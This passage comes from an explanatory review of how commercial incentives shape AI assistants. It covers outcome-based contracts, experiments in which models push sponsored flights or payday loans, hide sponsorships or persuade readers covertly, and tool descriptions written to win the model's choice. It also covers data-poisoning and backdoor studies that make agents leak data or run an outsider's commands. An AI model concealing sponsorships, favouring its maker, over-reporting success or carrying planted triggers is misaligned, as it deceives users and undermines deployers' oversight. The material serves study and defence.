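To fit the curve to real models, Sreenivas and Larson ran six small open-weight models on 2,962 mathematics questions and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from many disciplines. They recorded how many tokens each answer took and calculated the accuracy at every possible token budget. The curve explained at least 98% of the variation in each case once they added a burn-in period, which is the number of tokens a model uses before it gets anything right. On mathematics, burn-in ranged from 134 tokens for the smallest Llama model to about 1,000 for two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek R1.

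They then tested whether a supplier that did not know these curves would find the predicted switching point by trial and error. In each of 2,000 rounds, a learning algorithm was given a random share, picked one of two models and one of 21 token budgets, and received its profit on 16 questions as feedback. With two Llama models on mathematics, the predicted switch was at a share of 0.367, and the algorithm switched at 0.409. With the two DeepSeek models, the figures were 0.731 and 0.817. A second algorithm then took the buyer's role, trying 21 shares over 3,000 rounds against the trained supplier, and settled close to the theoretically recommended share.

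Some pairs of models had no switching point. The smaller DeepSeek model could reach 75% on mathematics, against 50% for the smallest Llama model, but its burn-in alone cost the supplier about 7.4 points per question, and the algorithm did not learn to use it at any share. In another pair, a Gemma model cost 50% more per token than the smaller DeepSeek model but needed far fewer tokens, and the algorithm always chose the Gemma model. So a higher price per token does not always give the supplier a reason to substitute a model with a lower one.

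These experiments are better evidence for the mathematics than for how the market behaves. Sreenivas and Larson set the token prices themselves, mostly at levels that would produce a switch, and based the supplier's algorithm on the form of the theoretical solution. They also tried three larger language models in the supplier's role, with instructions to maximise profit. All three used the stronger model more often as the share rose, but two used it more than was profitable at low shares, and all three spent too few tokens.

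### Buyers who can leave

The contracts described so far cover a single answer or a fixed amount of work. Many AI services have no set end, because customers can cancel a subscription or stop sending requests at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom can cause payment for results to fail.

Suppose the supplier earns a fixed sum for each success and the client leaves after the first one, as someone might who needs a single mathematical proof. The supplier receives exactly one payment whichever model it runs, so it cares only about the cost of getting there. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost to a first success is c/p. Velasevic and colleagues take figures for two older Anthropic models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. On a set of 50 software tasks,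 Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03 per task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at 8.05. The expected costs are therefore

27.03 / 0.61 ≈ 44.3 and 8.05 / 0.50 = 16.1.

The supplier saves about 28 by using the weaker model, even though it needs two attempts on average instead of 1.6. A higher payment doesn't change this, since it adds the same amount to both profits. The stronger model is worth using only if the ratio of its success rate to the weaker model's is at least as large as the ratio of their costs per attempt. Here its success rate is 1.22 times as high, but each attempt costs 3.36 times as much. These costs are the prices customers pay for access, so they fit a reseller better than Anthropic itself.

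The client can also pay a large sum only if every task succeeds. When the number of tasks is fixed in advance, this gets the supplier to use the stronger model for the lowest expected payment. But if the client leaves at the first failure, the record always ends with a failure, so the supplier is never paid and has no reason to bear the cost of the stronger model.

Limiting the length of the contract does not solve the problem. Suppose there are at most two tasks, and the client pays only if every task performed succeeds. The strong model costs the supplier 1 per task and succeeds three times in four, while the cheap one costs nothing and succeeds once in four. If the supplier knows the length in advance, a payment of 2 for one task or 4 for two is just enough to make the strong model worthwhile. But if the client leaves after a success on the first task and otherwise stays for the second,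 the supplier earns an average of 0.25 after costs with the strong model and 0.50 with the cheap one.

Velasevic and colleagues fix this by basing payment on the whole record. After each task, the client updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the cheap model divided by their probability under the strong one. With the two Claude models, a success multiplies the ratio by 0.50/0.61, or about 0.82, and a failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39, or about 1.28. The client pays when it leaves. It pays a fixed sum if the ratio is 1 or less, meaning that the record fits the strong model at least as well as the cheap one, and nothing if the ratio is higher.

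The supplier is paid for 12 successes in 20 tasks, which give a ratio of 0.67, but not for 11, which give 1.05. Failures before the first success now count against the supplier, and earlier successes still count in its favour if the client leaves after a failure. For example, a client who leaves after two successes and one failure must pay, because the ratio is 0.86.

The fixed sum must be large enough for the exit rule that is hardest to guard against. For each rule, Velasevic and colleagues divide the extra cost of the strong model by the total variation distance, a measure of how different the two models' records would look. The largest result is the required sum, and they prove that no contract with a smaller maximum payment works against every exit rule. For a client who always leaves after one task, the earlier pass–fail formula applies and gives 18.98/0.11, or about 173. This sum is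 large for a task costing 27 because one result is weak evidence of whether a model succeeds 61% or 50% of the time.

An honest supplier using the stronger model also risks going unpaid, which happens 39% of the time if the client leaves after one task. A more lenient cutoff reduces this risk but requires a larger fixed sum. For example, if the client pays unless the ratio exceeds 20, an honest supplier goes unpaid at most 5% of the time, no matter when the client leaves. In calculations with the leaderboard figures, the extra cost of not knowing the exit date rose as the cutoff became more lenient and as the maximum number of tasks grew from 25 to 200.

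If the client doesn't know each model's success rate, the supplier can promise a rate and the client can keep a running score that rises after a failure and falls after a success. The size of each change depends on a "stake" that the client chooses, and with the right stake the score equals the likelihood ratio. With the Claude figures, stakes close to the right one raised the required payment only slightly. But the client still needs the success rates and costs of both models to calculate that payment.

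A contract that deters a supplier from using one substitute model may not deter it from using others. Velasevic and colleagues designed a contract to get the supplier to use Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it also made Sonnet 4.5 a better choice for the supplier than every other Claude model on the leaderboard. But they used an invented example to show that deterring one substitute does not guarantee deterring another that is both less accurate and more expensive.

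The rule also does not ensure that either model is profitable for the supplier. In the Sonnet comparison, the newer model succeeded 72% of the time and cost 9.28 per task, while the older one succeeded 54% of the time and cost 7.78. For a single task, a payment of 8.33 on success would make the newer model the better choice, but it would bring in only 6 on average, so the supplier would need a separate upfront fee to cover its costs. As with the earlier contracts, the tests calculate how a profit-maximising supplier would respond and did not involve a real one.

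### Measurement, bargaining power and loyalty

All these contracts need a reliable measure of quality. Software tests can provide one for code, but a hotel recommendation is much harder to score, and careful checks cost money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that reduce this cost by having the buyer check only some answers carefully. In one calculation with three OpenAI models, the buyer first looks at an answer's length, which costs nothing. If the answer is long, the buyer pays $0.03 without further checks. If it is short, the buyer compares it with a reference answer from another model and pays $0.47 if the short answer is better.

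This contract made the most expensive of the three models the supplier's best choice. It also left the buyer 14% better off than the best contract without selective checks, assuming an answer better than the reference was worth $2. But the calculation treats each model's usual answer length as fixed, and a supplier could easily instruct a model to write more or less.

For programming tasks, the buyer can run a few tests and then decide whether to run more. Saig and colleagues found that the best policy depends on the price of a test. When tests are cheap, the buyer should run more after a perfect initial score. At higher prices, it should run more only after a complete failure, and at still higher prices it should stop after the initial tests whatever the score.

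Checking which model the supplier used can cost as much as the buyer would gain. If the strong model's work is worth 2 and costs 1, and a check that reveals the model also costs 1, nothing remains for the buyer. In theory, the buyer can bring the average cost of checking as close to zero as it likes by checking at random, very rarely, and paying a large amount when a check finds the strong model. But as the checks become rarer, that payment must grow without limit.

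The measure also has to come from someone other than the supplier. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, notes that an agent paid a bonus for reporting success earns the most by reporting it every time. In 240 runs of two language models on 60 tasks, Su also found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Allocating more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This fits the earlier point that payments work by influencing the supplier, not the model.

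Even with a good measure, the buyer needs enough bargaining power to set the terms. Artola Velasco and colleagues observe that suppliers currently set prices on their own, which leaves users with little leverage. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few suppliers dominate the market, only large customers will manage to negotiate payment by outcome. They also note that some suppliers promote it voluntarily. In its 2026 guidance on AI agents, for example, Amazon suggests paying a recruitment agent for each successful candidate screened and each hire. But a supplier that offers such terms can propose its own definition of success, and a booking service might prefer to count completed bookings rather than suitable rooms.

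A contract can also get a supplier to put in effort without keeping it loyal to the buyer. As in the earlier commission example, a share of the value keeps the supplier from favouring a sponsor's hotel only if the supplier would lose more by doing so than the sponsor pays. If the commission is the same whichever model the supplier runs, it affects the choice of model no more than a fixed fee does. The buyer could therefore pay enough to get the strong model, and the supplier could still use that model to sell the sponsor's rooms.

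## Experiments with sponsors' instructions and tool descriptions

A deployer can make a model favour a sponsor by adding a line to the system prompt. A tool supplier writes the tool's description and often decides the order of the results, though it can't write the system prompt. Researchers have tested both kinds of influence, mostly with travel and shopping tasks.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

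influence = P(product recommended | intervention) − P(product recommended | no intervention).

If an assistant recommends a hotel chain in 60% of conversations with a sponsor's instruction and 50% without it, the instruction's effect is 10 percentage points. Headline figures often include only the rate with the instruction, which overstates the effect if the model would sometimes have recommended the sponsored product anyway.

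### An instruction to favour certain airlines

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied relays) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged the model to prioritise a few sponsoring airlines, picked at random for each trial, but did not require it to. The model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of traveller.

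Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second test, the traveller asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and whether it disclosed the sponsorship. The table shows averages for five of the newest models.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when mentioning a sponsored alternative |
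|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the first column and the highest in the second, so a model that rarely favours the sponsor may still hide the sponsorship.

In the second test, the models influenced the traveller through emphasis and omission, without giving false facts about prices, flight times or stopovers. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight in 88% of cases, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Grok also described it more favourably than the requested flight in 96% of its answers. Because the sponsors were assigned at random, an impartial assistant would favour the sponsored flight at most half the time. On average, the models concealed the sponsored flight's price in 21% of the answers that mentioned it.

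The size of the commission made little difference. When Wu and colleagues stated the commission rate and the traveller's wealth in the prompt, most models responded more consistently to the wealth than to the commission. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed them by only a few points.

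In Inderst and Ottaviani's theory, by contrast, an adviser's bias grows with the difference between the commissions. Their theory still fits the booking site, which earns the commissions and decides whether to write the instruction. But once the site has written the instruction, a small commission may distort the advice as much as a large one.

Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to travellers whose messages suggested a privileged background (64.1% on average) than to those who seemed disadvantaged (48.6%). Some models recommended it even when the traveller had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, and the average rate across all models in that case was 21.4%.

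View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that these results show only that models follow instructions. It adds that the cheapest flight is not always the best one, which may explain part of the gap between rich and poor travellers. The sponsored flight was always the expensive one, so a model that assumed wealthy people prefer costlier airlines would produce the same gap. That assumption is a less convincing explanation for how often models picked the sponsored flight for disadvantaged travellers.

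The first point is correct about what the test measured, since the researchers wrote the instruction themselves. But a deployer with divided loyalties needs a model that follows its instructions at the user's expense. Instruction-following also doesn't explain all the results. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A deployer with good intentions would therefore have to test whether its instructions work.

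### Loans for people in financial trouble

Wu and colleagues also tested ten models on a user with serious money problems. The system prompt instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, but only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted the lenders in at most 1% of its answers. Every other model did so in at least 60%, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3 Next reached 100% when they used little or no reasoning.

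This result is harder to dismiss as obedience because the instruction contained a condition that protected the user, and most models promoted the loans even though it is hard to see how the condition was met. Claude's answers show that a model given such a prompt can refuse to promote something harmful.

A milder test used mathematics problems and a prompt that encouraged models to promote paid study services when the user needed them. All the models tried to solve the problems themselves, but Grok 4.1 Fast also mentioned a sponsor in 47% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.5 in 25%. GPT-5.1 never mentioned one, but it was among the models that frequently promoted payday loans, so a model's good behaviour with one kind of sponsor is poor evidence of how it will behave with another.

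### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, while the other flight had a similar schedule and cost $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53.0%.

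The researchers then added a short request to the traveller's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models. The highest rate for any model was 8%.

| Addition to the traveller's message | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
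|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Make a table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as an independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The table may explain only part of the effect, because the request also told the model how to choose. The same rule without a table worked almost as well for the open-weight models. A traveller who cares about more than price would need a different rule, and the experiment did not test one.

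The traveller's request reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to zero, while a system prompt from the deployer telling the model to serve only the customer reduced them to 26%. But travellers have to know to ask. The remedy also fails if a tool server leaves out the cheaper flight, because a neutral table will then leave it out too. And a deployer determined to favour its sponsors could write a much firmer instruction than the one in this test.

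The exception was payday loans, which the two OpenAI models promoted in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues did not try their four requests on this test. They argue that people in financial distress are in no position to compare offers, and that only safety training, which would teach the model to protect the user, can help them. They counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and related terms, which also picks up warnings against a lender, but a check of 30 answers suggested that this inflated the count by less than 2%.

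The replication also shows that these figures depend heavily on the scoring method. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge how models presented the sponsored alternative. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 answers from the first flight test, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on the judge. In the second test, two judges found a hidden sponsorship in about a third of the answers, while the third did so in only 5%. In an early run, one judge ran out of tokens before giving its verdicts, and the measured rate in the first flight test was 4.7%.

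The effect of the comparison request is more certain than the exact rates of concealment, because all three judges put the remaining rate for open-weight models below 2%.

### How sponsored recommendations affect people

A biased recommendation matters only if people follow it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

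Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top. The others talked to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2. In one version of the chat, sponsored books came first in the list of suggestions. In the other three, the model also had instructions to persuade the reader to choose them.

The last column of the table combines whether participants noticed any bias with whether they could identify the promoted books. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

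| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion that the model had to conceal | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion had a large effect, but the difference between the search page and the chat without persuasion was small enough to be chance. The five models produced similar results. Claude Opus 4.5 had often resisted the mild instruction in the flight test, but it was not significantly less persuasive than the others when the prompt explicitly told it to promote certain books.

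The labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, or about a tenth, and the difference could be due to chance. The earlier hotel example assumed that half of all travellers would reject a recommendation once they learned of the commission, which now looks optimistic. Models that had to hide their intent persuaded fewer people, but their persuasion was harder to detect.

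It is less clear that the readers were worse off. Salvi and colleagues offered each participant a dollar in exchange for the book they had chosen. In each condition, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, and the differences between conditions were not significant. After learning which books were sponsored, a net of about 5% of participants in the persuasion groups switched from keeping the book to taking the money.

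The readers may have valued their books about equally because the sponsored books were chosen at random, and so were no worse on average than the rest. A real sponsor might pay to promote a product because it is overpriced or sells poorly. E-books are also cheap, and choosing one depends a lot on taste, so the result can't be applied directly to hotels, where people can compare prices for similar rooms.

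### Influencing the question instead of the answer

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested GPT-6 Sol, a newer model than those in the flight and book experiments, on a different kind of task. The model asked a simulated shopper one question about what mattered to them. A separate recommender then read the answer and chose between two products without knowing which was sponsored.

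For example, one pair of headphones scores 9 on a first feature and 4 on comfort, while the sponsored pair scores 4 and 10. Both score 6 on battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and the shopper truthfully answers "comfort", so the recommender picks the sponsored pair. This is the wrong choice if the shopper cares most about the first feature, which the assistant didn't ask about.

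Li compared three sets of instructions in 40 cases. With a neutral instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. A mild instruction, which said that the platform benefited from one product but told the model to remain helpful, did not change any choices. An instruction to ask about the sponsored product's strength and avoid asking about its rival's raised the share to 70%. All 12 extra sponsored choices came from the 24 cases in which the sponsored product was not the best.

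The mild instruction's failure is encouraging, but it does not show that newer models have become more loyal. Li did not test older models, and asking a useful question is a different task from recommending a flight. The products and shoppers' preferences were also invented, and all the product categories followed the same numerical pattern.

An auditor who reads only the final recommendation would miss the influence of a slanted question. In the experiment, another model reviewed 20 of the recommendations that followed such a question and found all of them consistent with the shopper's answer, though five were clearly worse for the shopper than the best available choice. The same model did notice that the questions were one-sided.

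### Praise in a tool's description

A tool supplier can word its tool's description so that the assistant picks that tool over a rival's. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that simple edits to a description could substantially change which tool a model used when several seemed suitable. The study attributes this weakness to existing protocols, which don't tie a description to what the tool does.

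*MPMA* (2025) tested tool descriptions written to make a model choose the attacker's tool. The tests covered five models and eight kinds of MCP server, including weather, search and cryptocurrency tools. With DeepSeek, the attack succeeded about 79% of the time on average, with rates for different versions ranging from 0% to 100%. An ordinary supplier could use the same method to attract business without breaking into any system.

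Such tests don't make it clear whether models respond to praise or to useful information that comes with it. Wang (2026) separated the two in *Advertising to Agents*. In each trial, a model received a user's request and two tool listings, and had to call one of the tools. The listings differed in only one respect, and every pair appeared in both orders.

Combining four kinds of praise, none with checkable information, raised a tool's share of choices by 44 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 points for GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models. Each kind had a smaller effect alone. A specific, verifiable fact about the tool helped no more than the most effective single kind of praise. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance but describes the results as provisional until independent ratings of the phrases are complete.

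Praise could also lead a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When the weaker tool had a numerical limit that was too low, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from zero to 21%. In one task involving a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. But neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had. Praise might therefore help a lot if a hotel tool searches too few hotels, but not at all if it covers only Spain and the traveller asks for Oslo.

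Wang also tried listing each tool's limits in separate data fields, without any promotional text. Nano then chose the capable tool 88% of the time, compared with 49% when the limits and the praise were in ordinary prose. Most of that improvement came from removing the praise, which raised the rate to 84% even when the limits were still in prose. Wang recommends that tool directories not show the model promotional text when it is choosing a tool.

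### List order and "Sponsored" labels

When two options look equally good, their order can decide which one a model chooses. With identical listings, nano and mini each chose the first tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. Nano's preference disappeared when one tool clearly covered the wrong region. Order therefore matters most when the options are hard to tell apart, as in a hotel search that returns several similar rooms.

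Some models do not prefer the first position. In an exploratory study, Wang compared a promotional tool description with a neutral one across five models, then either labelled the promotional listing "Sponsored" or warned in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners.

| Model | Chose the promotional listing | Preferred position | Change with label | Change with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
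| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | First | −3 points | +1 |
| o4-mini | 92% | First | −34 points | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82% | First | −26 points | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 81% | First | −27 points | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | Second | −29 points | −12 |

These figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size, because Wang chose tasks in which earlier runs had shown large effects, and the promotional descriptions were also longer and mentioned what the tool could do.

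Most of the models responded strongly to the label, unlike the readers in the book experiment. This gives suppliers an incentive to leave the label out, because an honestly labelled tool or hotel could lose a large share of its recommendations. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found that real ads in tool results seldom carry a label.

An assistant's response to a sponsored label also depends on whom it works for. Pouryousef and colleagues report that models normally penalise options with such a label. Wadi and Ma (2026) varied the model's role in the system prompt and found a weaker penalty when the prompt named a booking platform as the model's principal, which is consistent with the deployer's incentives. The label could therefore protect travellers less when they use a booking site's assistant than when they use an independent one.

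*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes comparing such influences by the price difference each can offset. For example, if an assistant is equally likely to choose a €165 room with a badge and an otherwise identical €150 room without one, the badge is worth €15 to the hotel. The study found that the shopping assistants it tested responded to some marketing cues but not others, in a different pattern from people. The assistants also strongly preferred options near the start of the list, which could distort any test that does not vary the order.

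Measuring how much users lose to each influence would help deployers and regulators judge which influences matter. In the earlier hotel example, the traveller lost 10 when the supplier steered her to the worse hotel. The same scale could record how much she loses when a label or a favourable position changes the assistant's choice of tool. Wang's percentages measure how often the model changed its choice, not how much the tools differed in value. They also come from invented listings that were shown to a model only once. A deployer could remove a real tool that failed repeatedly, and an assistant with only one hotel tool has no other to choose.

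### Real sponsors and well-known brands

Researchers usually assign sponsorship at random to separate its effect from everything else about a product. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) cites evidence that language models favour global brands over regional and local ones. In the flight experiment, random assignment spread any such advantage evenly between sponsored and other airlines. Real sponsors are not chosen at random, and the best-known companies may also have the largest advertising budgets.

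Sponsorship could matter less or more than the experiments suggest. A famous hotel chain might gain little from paying if models would recommend it anyway. An unknown hotel could gain more, but a mild instruction might not overcome the model's tendency to recommend famous names. To find out, researchers would have to run the same requests about real hotels with and without the sponsor's instruction.

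The experiments also differ from how the largest assistants show ads. Qiu and Mei reviewed the companies' public documents in May 2026 and found that the main services kept labelled ads visibly separate from the generated answer. OpenAI said that ads appeared below ChatGPT's responses and did not influence them. Qiu and Mei knew of no service that disclosed an auction for placing sponsored content inside the answer. The flight and book experiments therefore test what a deployer could do with these models and are not evidence that the largest services do it. A smaller company that builds an assistant on the same models writes its own system prompt and need not follow the same policy.

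### Models that prefer their maker's products

A model may also favour a company without any instruction from a sponsor. *The Quiet Bundling*, published on the Free Systems blog, examined coding agents that had to add an AI service to a program. When the agents were free to choose, Anthropic's Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. The finished program will send its requests to the chosen company, and the program's owner will pay that company for them.

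The experimenters then told each agent that the other company's product was the better option. Codex mostly switched to the Claude kit, while Claude chose Anthropic's about as often as before. The results do not establish that either company trained its model to favour its own products, since a model may have seen more examples of its maker's software during training. In either case, a developer who accepts an agent's choice of its maker's product becomes the maker's customer.

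In the same study, agents asked to design a system for evaluating AI output tended to give their own model the most authoritative role. This recreates the problem Tirole described with the engineer and the worker, but no secret payment is needed. If a deployer lets an agent choose its own reviewer, the same company may supply both the work and the judgement of its quality.

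## Experiments with data from interested suppliers

Training data changes the model itself, so its effects can outlast the supplier's contract, whereas a sponsor's instruction or a tool description affects a model only while it is in the model's context. Data suppliers include firms that sell datasets, firms that employ people to label examples, developers whose models write examples for other models, and publishers whose pages a model reads.

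| Kind of data | What the supplier can change | What the buyer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Training documents and examples | Facts, opinions and habits the model learns | The text, though rarely all of it, and sometimes its origin |
| Human labels | Which answers count as good | The labels, how often labellers agree, how long they took |
| Examples written by another model | Traits carried over from that model | The text, but seldom the other model's instructions or training |
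| Documents retrieved at run time | What the model reads before it answers | The pages behind each answer, if the deployer keeps a log |

A deployer that buys a finished model usually can't inspect any of the first three, because the data belongs to the model's maker or to the maker's suppliers. It can test the model and may get a warranty about the data, but a warranty doesn't give it access to the data.

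### Why 250 documents matter more than 0.1%

Data poisoning means planting training data to change how a model behaves. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, so the model behaves normally in ordinary tests.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and each one's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to teach the model a crude behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach it, but 100 were not.

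The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning it took no more documents. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success had depended on that share, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

Because an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents rather than a constant share of the training data, adding clean data doesn't protect large models. Even a small supplier can do harm, and each new source is another way for 250 poisoned documents to get in. Random inspection hardly helps either. If the largest model's training documents averaged 1,000 tokens, about one in a million would be poisoned, and a buyer would have to read about 720,000 documents for an even chance of seeing a poisoned one.

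Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours, switching from English to German and obeying harmful requests. They taught the second through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But these behaviours are simpler than plausibly steering travellers towards a sponsor's hotels. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further clean training slowly weakened the language switch.

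Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn models of up to 4 billion parameters into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent run an outsider's command, survived, but it needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. In one series of tests, the finished agent ran the command on 20.0% of requests containing the cue when about 500,000 documents were poisoned, and on 1.4% when 2,500 were. A request counted if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, and each figure comes from a single training run. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour measured straight after the first stage, and is not a general threshold.

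Larger models were more vulnerable. With a different kind of cue and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

### Recordings of agents at work

Developers often train AI agents on traces, which are records of what another agent saw and did. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned traces so that the trained agent would send a user's confidential information to an outsider. On customer-service tasks for a shop, 100 poisoned samples added to about 4,000 clean ones made the agent leak data in 97% of tests, while 40 had no effect. On a set of web-browsing tasks, it took 225 poisoned samples to produce any leaks.

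The owner of a website or tool can poison a developer's training traces without selling the developer any data. Developers collect many traces by letting an agent use websites and tools, where an owner can plant instructions for the agent to find. If the agent obeys, its mistake becomes a training example. Before training on such traces, the shop model followed the planted instructions in 17% of tests, and afterwards it always did. A booking tool's supplier could in this way influence next year's model even if the deployer had disconnected the tool.

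Boisvert and colleagues tried four screening programs, which mostly failed to detect the poisoned data. The best one caught 69% of the poisoned web traces with no false alarms, but only 10% of the poisoned shop traces. Another flagged about half of the harmless shop traces, apparently because they contained addresses and card numbers. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as clean ones. When a developer started from a poisoned model, the leak rate stayed above 90% even after training on thousands of clean examples.

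These experiments imitate an intruder more than a supplier with a commercial interest. A screener could recognise a leak in a single trace. But if a data firm supplied traces in which agents booked one hotel chain slightly too often, every trace would show a legitimate booking, and a screener that judged them one at a time would have nothing to flag.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on examples that other models wrote. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that such examples can carry a preference that no reader would find in them, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, built on the same base model and trained only on those numbers, often named the owl as its favourite animal.

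If the effect were strong and general, a buyer could not rely on reading the data at all. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it is neither. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. When they trained the whole model, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt. One model that had picked up a preference for wolves named them in 50% of answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training.

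Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They adjusted the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, separately for each size of add-on. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving model, the model trained with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained the whole model. But training the whole model also passed on the preference when they used far more data, so the effect is not unique to LoRA. This is a problem for small deployers, who often choose LoRA because it is cheap and might expect a method that changes less of the model to be safer.

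A firmer limit is that transfer through numbers is strongest when both models share a base; Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer otherwise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to the model. A deployer may therefore be more exposed when it buys examples from the maker of its own base model than from a rival.

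Skills and conditional behaviours, as well as a preference for certain animals, can pass between related models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained one model to count letters and a second on the first model's answers to unrelated questions. The second model's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another test, a model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A model trained on its number lists did so for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In a third test, a model cheated in 58.3% of chess games after training on numbers from a model that cheated, compared with 10.9% before. The conditional behaviour is the most relevant to divided loyalties, because a supplier might want a preference to appear only when a customer is ready to buy. In all three tests the transfer was partial, and its strength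 depended heavily on the training set-up.

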